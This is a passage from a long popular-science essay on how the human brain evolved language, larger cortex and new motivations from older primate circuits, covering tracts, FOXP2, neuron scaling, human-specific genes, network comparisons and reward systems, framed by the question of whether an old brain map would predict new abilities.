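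At the frontal end, marmosets had a stronger link to area 45 than macaques did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convergent evolution, in which two lineages acquire a similar trait separately, perhaps because both humans and marmosets depend on complex vocal exchanges. But the marmosets' link did not differ significantly from the chimpanzees'. A simpler explanation might be that the common ancestor of all four species had a moderately strong link, which weakened in macaques. Studying other South American monkeys could help decide between the two explanations, but nobody has done so yet. The resemblance between marmosets and humans is also modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the left-hemisphere tract scored 0.26 between marmosets and humans and 0.20 between macaques and humans.

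### An old tract extended

The evidence suggests that evolution extended an old tract rather than producing a new one. An earlier comparison of auditory pathways, reported in Inverse's *Brain gain*, had already moved the pathway's estimated origin from 5 million to about 25 million years ago. If the marmoset tract is homologous, the pathway is at least 35 million years old. Researchers still disagree about whether the lower branch began to grow before or after humans and chimpanzees separated, but either way it grew from a bundle that already linked the frontal and temporal lobes.

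The extension probably also involved reuse. *Individual variation in the chimpanzee arcuate fasciculus predicts vocal and gestural communication* (2025) examined 67 chimpanzees and linked differences in the tract to differences in how they communicate. This correlation suggests that the tract's earlier function was related to its present one in humans, though it can't show that chimpanzees need the tract to communicate.

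A map of the ancestral tract would still be largely correct about where the fibres leave the frontal lobe, how they arch and where they end near the auditory cortex. But if the ancestor resembled living chimpanzees, the map would show the tract's lower branch in the left hemisphere at about 7 percent of the strength of the upper one, if at all. An observer might reasonably have ignored this connection, which later became a main route for language. Even a perfect map of the fibres wouldn't show the code or the content of the signals they carry. An observer could use it to find which areas could exchange information about a sentence, but would need recordings from those areas to read the sentence.

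### Direct control of the larynx

Language can be silent or signed, but speech requires rapid control of the larynx, which produces the voice. The motor neurons that control the larynx muscles are in the brainstem. In monkeys, the motor cortex influences these motor neurons through intermediate neurons. In humans, some fibres run directly from the motor cortex to the motor neurons. *Five Breakthroughs* lists this direct connection and the enlarged arcuate fasciculus as the two main differences in wiring between humans and other primates. The direct fibres could allow a speaker to switch the voice on and off for each consonant and adjust its pitch within a word.

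The human evidence is old and comes from few people, mainly patients who died after strokes, whose degenerating fibres anatomists could trace. The contrast may also be less sharp than it seems, because in 2012 Erich Jarvis, a neuroscientist who studies vocal learning, and his colleagues reported a sparse direct projection in mice. If a sparse projection became much stronger in one lineage, that would resemble the change Becker describes in the arcuate fasciculus.

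Other primates also have some voluntary control over their calls. Monkeys can learn to call on cue, and Zhang, Song and Tan describe an experiment in which 180 of 545 neurons in the lower prefrontal cortex were active when macaques vocalized. Citro, Dell'Acqua and Catani (2026), in *Evolution of the frontal aslant tract and implications for primate vocalization*, report that monkeys, chimpanzees and humans share two frontal regions for vocalization and a tract that joins them. In humans the tract is larger, mostly toward the front, and stronger on the left. Citro and colleagues propose that speech arose when humans exapted this older vocal network to put speech sounds in order.

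The direct projection gives an old kind of fibre a new or much stronger target, so it is closer to extension than to duplication or replacement. The old map would be wrong about the route from cortex to larynx, except for its last step, where the motor neurons still contract the same muscles. A decoder that converted these neurons' activity into muscle tension should therefore work as well in a speaking human as in a calling ape. It would show when the voice was on and how its pitch changed, but it would miss much of the rest of speech, which the tongue and lips produce.

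Zhang and colleagues cite recordings from paralysed patients in which the premotor cortex near areas 44 and 45 held enough information about speech movements to drive a speech prosthesis, while area 44 seemed less involved in carrying out speech. An observer relying on evidence from macaques might instead connect a speech decoder to areas 44 and 45, because neurons in their macaque counterparts become active before a call.

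### Song and speech pathways as copies

Few animals learn the sounds they make by imitation. Humans are the only primates that do it well, but songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds also do. In a 2015 paper, Chakraborty and Jarvis proposed that whole brain pathways can duplicate, an idea they based largely on these birds.

A songbird has two connected vocal pathways. One runs from the forebrain down to the motor neurons of the vocal organ and produces the song. The other is a loop from a cortex-like area to the basal ganglia, then to the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, and back to the cortex-like area. The loop matters most for learning. Damage to it in a young bird prevents normal song from developing, but an adult with the same damage can usually still sing the song it has already learned.

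Mammals have similar loops for learning other movements, and humans seem to use one for the voice. *Unifying the gestural and the vocal in the evolution of culture* describes a scanning experiment in which imitating a pitch activated the larynx motor cortex and the basal ganglia more than producing a pitch without imitation.

Jarvis and his colleagues noticed that the song areas in all three groups of birds lie beside areas that become active when the birds hop or fly. These movement areas are connected in much the same way as the song areas, and birds that don't learn songs have them too. In the duplication account, an embryo's developmental program for a movement pathway ran an extra time. The original pathway continued to control the body, while the copy connected to the vocal motor neurons and specialized. Human speech pathways would have arisen in the same way, but separately.

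Parrots provide some of the best evidence that brain pathways were duplicated. They have a second song system wrapped around the first, whereas songbirds and hummingbirds have only one. Humans have two larynx areas in the motor cortex of each hemisphere, while monkeys appear to have one. Jarvis's group found that bird song areas and human speech areas share unusual patterns of gene activity. Some of these genes guide growing nerve fibres, which suggests how a copied pathway could have reached a new target.

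All of this evidence is indirect, however. We would also expect neighbouring areas with similar connections and genes if part of an existing movement pathway had specialized in the voice without being copied. Duplication should leave the original pathway complete, with extra tissue beside it, whereas specialization would take tissue away from it. No one has identified a genetic change that copies a whole pathway, and no living ape shows an intermediate stage.

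An old map would be more useful if the pathway duplicated than if part of it specialized. If it duplicated, the map would still be right about body movement, and researchers could use it to guess where to look for the copy, how its parts connect and which loop it needs for learning. The code might also apply to the copy, if both pathways specify movements in similar ways. If part of the old pathway specialized instead, the map would be wrong about that part, and a decoder attached there would output limb movements while the animal sang. In either case, the map would not have predicted that a vocal pathway would evolve.

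### FOXP2

Researchers have also looked for the genetic basis of vocal learning in the basal ganglia loops. In 2001 geneticists traced an inherited speech disorder in a British family, known as the KE family, to a mutation in the gene FOXP2, which newspapers soon called the language gene. About half the family's members across three generations had the disorder. They had trouble with grammar and with producing sequences of mouth movements. FOXP2 makes a protein that controls the activity of other genes.

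The FOXP2 protein has hardly changed in mammals. *FOXP2*, a 2013 review, reports that the human version differs from the mouse version at three amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and from the chimpanzee version at two of those three. Two changes since the split from chimpanzees seemed like a lot for such a stable protein. In 2002 Wolfgang Enard, Svante Pääbo and their colleagues reported signs of a selective sweep, in which a useful variant spreads so quickly that the DNA around it spreads too, leaving little variation nearby. They estimated that this had happened within the last 200,000 years, around the time modern humans appeared. The finding encouraged the idea that a recent mutation had made language possible.

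Researchers soon found that Neanderthals had both changes. This cast doubt on the date, because the ancestors of Neanderthals had separated from those of modern humans well before then. A sweep might still have involved another part of the gene. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* mentions a variant in a regulatory region of FOXP2 that nearly all living people have and Neanderthals lacked.

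In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson, Brenna Henn and their colleagues looked for the sweep in a much larger and more diverse set of genomes and did not find it. They attributed the original result to its sample, which was small and included few people of African ancestry. Mixing populations with different histories in this way can make past population growth look like selection. Older reviews that describe the two changes as probably favoured by selection predate this correction. The reanalysis does not rule out that selection acted in the more distant past or that the changes have an effect.

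Experiments on mice suggest that the two human amino acid changes in the gene FOXP2 affect the brain. Mice given the human amino acids learned differently, and neurons in the loops between their cortex and basal ganglia branched and adjusted their connections differently. The mice did not become vocal learners. One of the two changes also arose independently in some bats and carnivores. Whales have neither change, although they learn sounds. In 2007 Sebastian Haesler and his colleagues reduced the gene's activity in the basal ganglia of young zebra finches, and the birds copied their tutors' songs inaccurately and incompletely.

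FOXP2 is therefore an example of genetic reuse. An old gene that affects how animals learn movements also affects how people learn to speak. It does not explain most ordinary differences in language ability, since *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link to language skills.

Knowledge of the gene in other animals would have helped researchers predict where in the human brain to look for its effects. A researcher who knew that it affects the basal ganglia of mice would have had good reason to examine the same structures in the KE family. Brain scans of the family showed that one of these structures, the caudate nucleus, was unusually small. The mouse research would have given much less reason to expect that the family's main difficulty would be with speech.

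## Brain enlargement, new genes and culture

The arcuate fasciculus and FOXP2 are both much older than language, so neither explains by itself why only humans have language. The most obvious difference between human and chimpanzee brains is size, with the human brain about three times as large. If evolution had only enlarged the brain, an old map of it would need little more than stretching.

### Counting neurons

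The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has made the best-known case that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. She and Roberto Lent developed a way to count neurons by dissolving the brain. Detergent breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and almost every cell has one nucleus. The researchers stir the mixture until it is uniform, count the nuclei in a few small samples and multiply to estimate the total. A stain that marks only neurons distinguishes them from other cells. In 2009 her group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum.

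Within a group of related mammals, brain mass M depends on the number of neurons N roughly as

M = cNᵇ,

where c and b are constants for that group. In rodents b is about 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much (10 to the power 1.55), because larger rodent brains also have larger neurons. In primates b is close to 1, and ten times as many neurons means a brain about ten times as heavy. By her group's calculation, a rodent brain enlarged to the human mass of 1.5 kilograms would have about 12 billion neurons, while a primate brain of that mass would have about 93 billion. The human count is within 8 percent of the primate figure.

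*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 paper from the same group, reports that the human cortex also has as many neurons as expected for a primate, relative to the rest of the brain excluding the cerebellum. Some other primates have a higher ratio. The rule for primates does not hold for all mammals. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014) found that hoofed mammals have a highly folded cortex with few neurons (*Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*).

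According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, and Herculano-Houzel suggests that this alone might account for human intelligence. The total number of neurons can't be a sufficient explanation, because her group later counted 257 billion in an African elephant. Only about 6 billion of those were in its cortex, so the number of cortical neurons might be a better guide. But another team, using a different method, estimated that a pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number.

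The scaling rule also doesn't describe how neurons connect. Two brains could have the same mass and number of neurons but different wiring, so the rule doesn't exclude a reorganization.

### Uneven growth

The cortex grew unevenly. A human's cortex has about ten times the surface area of a macaque's, but the primary visual cortex is only about twice as large. Most of the extra growth was in association cortex, the areas that combine information rather than handling one sense or controlling movement directly.

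Researchers have argued most about the prefrontal cortex. *An evolutionary gap in primate default mode network organization* (Garin, Hori and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements showing that the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, is up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For the white matter beneath it, which is mainly connecting fibres, the figures are 2.4 and 1.7. But Herculano-Houzel's group found that the prefrontal cortex contains about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Both results could be right if human prefrontal neurons are more widely spaced and have more connections. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* (Van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that these neurons do have larger branches and more synapses, the contacts through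 which neurons signal to one another.

Uneven growth might still be part of a general primate pattern. In 2013, Tristan Chaplin and his colleagues compared monkeys with brains of different sizes and found that the areas that are disproportionately large in bigger monkey brains are mostly the same ones that expanded in humans. An observer who had mapped several monkey species could have roughly predicted from this pattern how different areas would expand in the human brain.

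Stretching would not account for all the differences in wiring. When Bryant and colleagues compared connections across the whole cortex, humans differed most from chimpanzees in the temporal and parietal lobes, with another strong difference in the upper frontal lobe. For example, the human temporoparietal junction, an area that helps people work out what others believe, connects strongly with a tract from the visual pathway. The best-matching areas in chimpanzees and macaques lack this connection. Bryant and colleagues conclude that no single evolutionary event produced the human pattern.

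### Human-specific genes and shared cell types

Some of the growth probably came from genes that only humans and their extinct relatives have. Several of these arose by duplication with divergence. For example, ARHGAP11B is a partial copy of an older gene and appeared about 5 million years ago, after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. A later change to one letter of its DNA gave its protein a different ending and a new effect. The protein increases the number of certain stem cells in the embryo's cortex, which then produce more neurons. In 2020 Michael Heide and his colleagues reported that marmoset fetuses with the gene developed a larger cortex that had begun to fold, although a marmoset's cortex is normally almost smooth.

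NOTCH2NL began as a defective partial copy of NOTCH2, a gene that helps keep stem cells from maturing. Chimpanzees and gorillas still have only defective copies. In the human lineage, DNA from the original gene repaired a copy 3 to 4 million years ago. In 2018 two teams showed that the repaired gene delays the maturing of stem cells in the cortex, so they have time to multiply and eventually produce more neurons.

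SRGAP2C instead affects connections between neurons. This incomplete copy of the gene SRGAP2 appeared about 2.4 million years ago, and its protein blocks the protein made by the original gene. As a result, synapses take longer to mature, and each neuron ends up with more of them. Ewoud Schmidt and his colleagues reported in 2021 that neurons in mice with SRGAP2C received more input from other parts of the cortex, and that the mice were better at learning to tell sensations apart. Because the copy interferes with the original gene, this is not a pure case of a copy changing while the original keeps its function.

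The three genes act on stem cells or synapses in much of the cortex and do not specify any new circuit. They could therefore have made the cortex larger and more densely connected without determining what any area does. It is uncertain how far results in mice and marmosets apply to human evolution, because researchers put the genes into brains that differed from those of human ancestors in many other ways.

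Two large studies, which classified hundreds of thousands of cells by their active genes, found that humans share most types of cortical cell with other primates. Shaojie Ma and colleagues studied the prefrontal cortex of humans, chimpanzees, macaques and marmosets in 2022, and Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues studied the middle temporal gyrus of the same species and gorillas in 2023. Within the shared types, however, hundreds of genes are active at levels found only in humans, and many of these genes affect synapses. Human evolution therefore seems to have changed how strongly cortical cells influence one another more than it changed which types of cells the cortex contains.

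### The default mode network

Differences between species may be easier to interpret in whole networks, such as the default mode network. This is a set of areas more active when people rest or think about themselves than when they concentrate on a task. Two of its main parts are the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back.

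Garin and his colleagues studied which brain areas have activity that rises and falls together at rest in humans, macaques, marmosets and mouse lemurs. In humans, the two areas belonged to the same network. In the other species, they were mainly in separate networks, and the posterior cingulate cortex was more closely linked to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The correlations below measure how closely activity in the posterior cingulate cortex matched activity in each frontal area.

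| Species | Medial prefrontal cortex | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Macaque | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Marmoset | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Mouse lemur | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The figures can't be compared between rows because the scanners and image quality differed, but the order within each row is informative. The link to the medial prefrontal cortex is present in every species but is the stronger of the two only in humans. The human result depends on where researchers draw the borders of brain regions. When Garin's team used standard anatomical maps instead, the two human correlations were about equal (0.60 and 0.58), although the difference in macaques and marmosets remained.

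Shapiro reports in *International collaboration reveals how the human brain evolved to harness abstract thought* that Christos Constantinidis, who led the research, suggests the link between the two systems may have made abstract thought possible and led to the rapid evolution of human cognition. But the study included no apes, and Garin and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chimpanzee network closely resembled the human one. If that is right, the link became strong before humans and chimpanzees separated, so it can't be what distinguishes human thought from chimpanzee thought.

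It isn't clear which monkey network corresponds to the human default mode network. *Anatomical and functional investigation of the marmoset default mode network* also found only weak links with the medial prefrontal cortex, in both scans and anatomy. Okuno, Ichinohe and Woodward (2024), in *A reappraisal of the default mode and frontoparietal networks*, argue that some researchers have been looking at the wrong marmoset network, one that corresponds to a human network for controlling attention and behaviour. If so, part of the difference between marmosets and humans might come from comparing networks that aren't counterparts. *Macroscale cortical organization and a default-like apex transmodal network* stresses that the overall arrangement of networks is the same in both species. In macaques, by contrast, *A Hybrid RF Coil for Whole‐Brain Imaging in Non‐Human Primates*, a 2026 paper about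 scanner hardware, shows the posterior cingulate cortex connected with medial prefrontal areas.

These findings suggest that humans have a more tightly integrated version of an old network. *Hippocampal connectivity patterns echo macroscale cortical evolution in the primate brain* reaches a similar conclusion from macaques, in which a parietal part of the network seems incompletely integrated. A map of the older network would show most of the right areas but underestimate how closely some of them work together in humans.

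### The multiple-demand network in macaques

In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (2026), Mione, Prins and colleagues compared the multiple-demand network in 34 people and two macaques using similar mazes. The participants briefly saw a goal, then had to remember it and move their eyes toward it one step at a time, choosing between two open paths. In the control task, they had no goal and followed the only open path. The researchers subtracted brain activity during the control task from activity during the goal task, leaving activity related to decisions about the goal.

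In both species, the maze activated areas in the upper inner part of the frontal lobe, the parietal lobe, the insula and nearby cortex, and the back of the temporal lobe. The clearest difference was on the outer side of the frontal lobe, where humans had several patches of activity and the macaques had one large patch. This could mean that an ancestral area expanded and divided into several.

It could also be an artefact. The researchers warn that they may have missed some activity because they tested only two monkeys, and in one of them the frontal activity did spread further down, into areas 44 and 45. They also blurred the monkey images more than the human ones, with a 4-millimetre filter instead of a 2-millimetre one, although a macaque's brain is much smaller. This could merge separate patches of activity. The editors of the journal eLife, which published the preprint with reviews, call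 the evidence incomplete because of such differences in method. The monkeys' mazes always took two steps and the human ones took up to six, but this probably matters less because the human result hardly changed when the researchers used only two-step mazes.

A third comparison also points to rearranged prefrontal areas. Miyamoto, D’Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, studied whether four macaques could predict their own performance. On each trial, a monkey chose between two puzzles about the direction of moving dots. One was easy but gave a reward only some of the time. The other always gave a reward for a correct answer but varied in difficulty, so choosing well required the monkey to estimate its chance of answering correctly. The monkeys could do this, but they did it as well as humans only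 when the puzzles were fairly easy.

Two neighbouring areas of the macaque prefrontal cortex handled the two kinds of probability. Humans use an area further forward for similar judgements, and its connections resemble those of the two macaque areas combined. Someone with a map of the macaque brain would therefore have trouble matching the human area to any single macaque area, even though the map would contain most of the relevant information.

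Some human brain areas may have no anatomical counterpart in other primates. *The prefrontal operculum, a human-specific hub for the cognitive control of speech* argues that other primates lack the part of the prefrontal cortex that covers the front of the insula in humans. An area elsewhere in the macaque brain could still serve a similar function.

### Learning an association in both directions

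A child who learns that an animal is called "dog" can recognize the animal when they hear the word and say the word when they see the animal. Van Kerkoerle and his colleagues tested whether macaques also reverse associations without being taught to. For three days, they presented 31 people and two macaques with pairs of an object and a spoken nonsense word, always in the same order. They then scanned the participants' brains while presenting mostly the familiar pairs, with some mismatched pairs and some reversed pairs. Half of the reversed pairs were also mismatched. If the brain had stored the association in both directions, it should respond more strongly to a mismatch even when the order was reversed.

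In the human brains, mismatches increased activity in both the learned order and the reverse, and the researchers found no area where the order made a significant difference. The response covered much of the multiple-demand network and parts of the language network, on both sides of the brain. The monkeys responded to mismatches only after two more weeks of exposure, and then only in the learned order and mainly in sensory areas.

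The spoken words might have been a poor choice for monkeys, so the researchers ran a second experiment with abstract shapes as labels and larger rewards for some pairs. The three monkeys tested now learned the pairs from only 24 exposures each, and their brain response extended to the prefrontal cortex, but it still did not carry over to reversed pairs. In 24 people, the response again did carry over, and they rated the correct reversed pairs as nearly as familiar as the pairs they had seen most often.

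The result fits earlier experiments on behaviour. In one, 20 baboons learned pairs of shapes to over 80 percent accuracy but scored only 54 percent, barely above chance, when the order was reversed. Human education is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because infants of four to five months also reverse associations. But van Kerkoerle's team tested only four monkeys and no apes. They also cite a sea lion and a beluga whale that seem to have reversed associations without specific training, and the baboons relearned reversed pairs slightly faster when these matched what they had learned before. The difference between species may therefore be one of degree, even if it is large.

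This finding poses a bigger problem for an old map than the others in this section do. Macaques have a counterpart of the multiple-demand network, so the map would include roughly the right areas. But it would give an observer no reason to expect those areas to link an arbitrary sign with its meaning in both directions. An observer relying on monkey data would look for the association in the sensory areas, where the researchers found no such response in humans.

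### A single mutation for syntax

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose in their 2016 book *Why Only Us* that the decisive change was small and sudden. They reduce syntax to an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a new one. It can combine "the" with "dog", then combine the result with "chased", and so on without limit. They argue that Merge probably arose in one step, through a minor rewiring of the brain in one individual, because it could not exist in partial form. They date this to between about 200,000 years ago, when modern humans appeared, and about 60,000 years ago, when some of them left Africa.

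This is the closest thing in the scientific literature to the leap in Soares's story, yet it implies very little anatomical reorganization. A map of the earlier brain would still be right about nearly everything except one connection, but that connection would make possible kinds of thought that the map did not show. Berwick and Chomsky suggest that the change may have completed a loop of fibres between the frontal and temporal lobes, but evidence from chimpanzees suggests that those fibres developed from older ones.

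In 2020 Bart de Boer, Bill Thompson, Andrea Ravignani and Cedric Boeckx replied with a calculation from population genetics. A helpful mutation usually disappears by chance while only a few individuals carry it. If it raises the number of surviving offspring by a small fraction s, its probability of spreading to everyone is about 2s. A mutation with an advantage of 10 percent is therefore about ten times as likely to spread as one with an advantage of 1 percent.

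However, mutations with large advantages are also much rarer. As an invented example, suppose that helpful mutations have an average advantage of 1 percent and that the probability of an advantage greater than s falls off exponentially, as e^(−s/0.01). Then 37 percent of helpful mutations have an advantage above 1 percent, but only about 0.005 percent have one above 10 percent. The large ones are about 8,000 times as rare, which far outweighs their tenfold better chance of spreading. Many tiny mutations are not the most likely route either, because all of them would have to arise and spread. De Boer and his colleagues conclude that the most probable history involves a moderate number of mutations with moderate advantages.

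This means that the speed of the change doesn't favour a single mutation, though one is still possible, since unlikely events do occur in evolution. Pedro Tiago Martins and Boeckx also answer the argument that there is no half of Merge by pointing out that an operation that is simple to define may still need many biological changes before a brain can perform it. The reversal experiment also counts somewhat against Berwick and Chomsky. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues interpret the widespread human response as a sign that several networks have symbolic abilities, and that a single language faculty is therefore unlikely to be the source of them all.

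### More capacity or a combination of abilities

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argued in 2024 that human intelligence arose from a general increase in the amount of information the brain can process, not from a special mechanism for language, mathematics or social reasoning. On this view, humans became able to remember more items, follow longer sequences and learn from more data, and eventually to master systems that had been out of reach. Similarly, a computer with more memory can run programs that one with less memory but the same design cannot.

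The capacity theory implies the least reorganization. It fits well with the neuron counts and the duplicated genes, and with the finding that macaques could predict their own performance only on easier puzzles. But it does not easily explain selective differences. The tract changes affect some connections far more than others, and macaques that learn a pair of pictures quickly still don't reverse it, although reversal hardly seems to demand more memory. Greater capacity may have been necessary for the other changes but not enough to produce them. If greater capacity was the main change, an old map should remain useful for individual circuits, and its main error would be underestimating how much information they could handle and what they could achieve together.

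In *What enables human language?* (2025), Inbal Arnon and nine colleagues propose instead that language came from several abilities with separate histories. They examine three cases: learning to produce new sounds, the emergence of linguistic structure, and the social motives behind communication. Other species have some of these abilities, such as vocal learning in songbirds, but only humans combine them all. Much of language's structure then developed as people learned it from one another, because easily learned patterns are more likely to survive.

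On this account, there may have been no single leap. An observer who understood each component fairly well beforehand could still have failed to predict what would happen once they worked together. Comparisons of brain networks favour this kind of gradual history, with some changes before the split from chimpanzees and others after. But the account fits almost any sequence of changes, and would be easier to test if it specified which abilities had to come first.

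### Culture on a nearly constant brain

The last possibility is that much of the leap happened outside the brain. In cumulative culture, each generation adds to what it learns from the one before, so people use tools and ideas that nobody could have invented alone. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, which turns forward but does not slip back. The humanities graduates who did barely better than guessing on advanced mathematics had the same kind of brain as the mathematicians, but they lacked years of training in ideas that had accumulated over centuries.

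Culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised by humans do not learn to talk or use grammar as children do. People first needed brains that could learn from others as well as children do. The approximate dates help to show how much those brains changed afterward.

| Years ago | Brain and genes | Tools and culture |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | ARHGAP11B appears | |
| 3 to 4 million | Working NOTCH2NL appears | Oldest known stone tools (3.3 million) |
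| 2.4 million | SRGAP2C appears | |
| 1.7 to 1.5 million | Frontal lobes take on a humanlike shape | |
| 600,000 | | Stone tools start to become much more complex |
| 300,000 | Brain size within the modern range | |
| 140,000 | | Early shell beads |
| 100,000 to 35,000 | Brain shape reaches its modern range | Pictures of animals in caves (about 50,000) |
| 5,000 | | Writing |

The dates for the brain come from genes and from the inner surface of fossil skulls, which preserves the brain's size and outline but not its wiring. The dates for culture are minimum ages, because wood, songs and speech leave few traces, and language leaves none. In 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and his colleagues estimated that language is at least 135,000 years old, because every human population has it and the first known division between populations happened about then.

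The three duplicated genes are much older than any of the art, and Neanderthals had them too, so they can't have triggered a late leap. One proposed later change is in the gene TKTL1. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and her colleagues reported that the modern human version produces more neurons in developing cortex than the Neanderthal version. Other researchers then pointed out that some people alive today carry the older version, apparently without ill effects, so the change is unlikely to be essential to modern thought.

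Brain shape is the best evidence for continued anatomical change. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found in 2018 that the skulls of early modern humans had room for a brain as large as ours but were less rounded, and that the rounder shape developed gradually. This change overlaps with the period when beads and paintings became more common. Changes in the brain may have contributed to that increase, or populations may have grown and exchanged more ideas. We can't tell which explanation is right from skull shapes and the ages of beads.

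The case for culture is much stronger after about 35,000 years ago. A brain map made then would probably fit an illiterate adult today about as well as the person it came from. But it would not show the word area that appears when that adult learns to read, or indicate that people would later study topology. Culture changes much faster than anatomy, so an observer who tracked only the brain's size and wiring could have followed its growth for millions of years and still had almost no warning of what people would later use it to think about.

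## Old drives and rewards with new objects

People also came to want things that no earlier primate had wanted, such as money and university degrees. The sharp left turn argument is about goals as well as skills, so it matters whether the old motivation circuits still explain what people pursue. Many of these circuits are far older than the primates, which might make them easier to trace through human evolution than the circuits for language.

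### Hunger and the hypothalamus

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps control body temperature, sleep, thirst, hunger, the stress response, and sexual and parental behaviour. Hunger is one of the best understood drives. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, so the amount in the blood indicates how much energy the body has stored. When leptin is plentiful, POMC neurons in the hypothalamus reduce appetite, and AgRP neurons there do less to increase it. Mutations that disrupt this pathway cause severe obesity in humans, mice and many other vertebrates.

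Until recently, most detailed knowledge of the hypothalamus came from rodents. Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus*, classified more than 430,000 human cells by their active genes and compared the neurons with those of mice. Most types matched, but 131 of the 413 human types had no mouse counterpart, partly because the two samples covered different parts of the hypothalamus. In the areas that both samples covered well, about a third of the human types were still unmatched. Other parts may have changed less, since *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types* reports a strong resemblance between the two species in one nucleus.

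These differences can matter in practice. The weight-loss drug semaglutide activates the receptor for the hormone GLP-1, and researchers think it works partly through POMC neurons. In mice, the POMC neurons with this receptor are a separate population from those with the leptin receptor, but Tadross and colleagues found both receptors in the same population of human POMC neurons. Someone with a map of the mouse hypothalamus would therefore know which drive the drug affects and roughly where it acts, but could be wrong about which cells respond to it.

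### Dopamine and the value of new things

An animal also has to learn what will satisfy its drives. Much of this learning depends on neurons in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, that release the chemical messenger dopamine. They release it mainly in the frontal lobe and in the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Many of these neurons seem to signal a reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected. In its simplest form, the error is

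δ = r + V(new) − V(old),

where r is the reward received at that moment, and V(old) and V(new) are the amounts of future reward the animal expected just before and expects now.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice, and found that their firing changed with δ. Suppose a drop is worth 1. If the monkey doesn't expect the drop and expects nothing more after it, δ = 1 and the neurons fire strongly. Once the monkey has learned that a light always precedes the juice, the light raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so δ = 1 and the neurons fire at the light. When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and their firing doesn't change. If the juice doesn't come, δ = −1 and they fire less than usual.

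The formula doesn't specify what the reward is, so an animal can learn to value a light and a person can learn to value a banknote. The standard for a reward can also be learned. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes dopamine neurons in young songbirds that respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of its tutor's song. The error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate instead of practising. Dopamine was therefore already linked to learned goals in animals without money or language.

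### Food, sex and money in the scanner

If money uses the old value circuits, it should activate the same areas as food and sex. In 2013 Guillaume Sescousse and his colleagues tested this by combining 87 imaging studies, with 1,452 participants in total. Money, food and erotic pictures all activated the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the amygdala (a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important in emotion).

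The rewards also differed in where they activated the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Money activated an area further forward than food or erotic pictures did. According to *Effective connectivity of the amygdala*, earlier comparisons linked money with the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, and erotic pictures with the side of the orbitofrontal cortex and the hypothalamus. These differences make sense if money acquires value through learning without taking over a drive of its own. Appetite for money also doesn't fade as appetite for food does. In an experiment described in *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, chocolate milk lost value once people had drunk enough of it, but money did not.

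Drugs can show whether two rewards depend on the same chemistry even when they activate the same brain area. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, weakened the response to erotic pictures in the ventral striatum, amygdala and parts of the frontal lobe. It had no significant effect on the response to winning money. This suggests that the two rewards differ in their chemistry, but a significant effect on only one of them does not by itself establish a difference. The pictures also give pleasure immediately, whereas money won in the scanner is only promised. *Differential Noradrenergic Modulation of Monetary Reward and Visual Erotic Stimulus Processing* (Graf, Wiegers and colleagues, 2018) also reports that the two rewards are affected differently by a drug, in this case the antidepressant reboxetine, which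 weakens the nucleus accumbens response to erotic pictures.

Some of the apparent differences may come from the experiments themselves. People usually win money in a game but receive food as a sip of liquid, so the two tasks differ in more than the reward. Jauhar, Fortea and colleagues (2021), in *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward*, point out that earlier meta-analyses of reward either covered a single monetary task or mixed many tasks and kinds of reward. Roberts, Giesbrecht and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analysis of fMRI Studies*, note that most research on sugar used few participants and gave conflicting results about reward.

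The overlap between rewards is therefore real but loose. Research on social pain shows how misleading such an overlap can be.

### Does rejection use the circuits for pain?

Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003), in *Does Rejection Hurt?*, proposed that rejection hurts in more than a metaphorical sense. Young mammals die if they lose their caregivers, so the system that keeps them close may have "piggybacked" on the older system for physical pain. This became one of the best-known hypotheses of neural reuse.

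According to Scientific American, the researchers scanned 13 students during Cyberball, a computer game of catch. The students believed the other two players were real people in other scanners. In the first scan they only watched, supposedly because of a technical fault, and in the second they played. In the third they received seven throws, and then the other two threw only to each other for about 45 throws.

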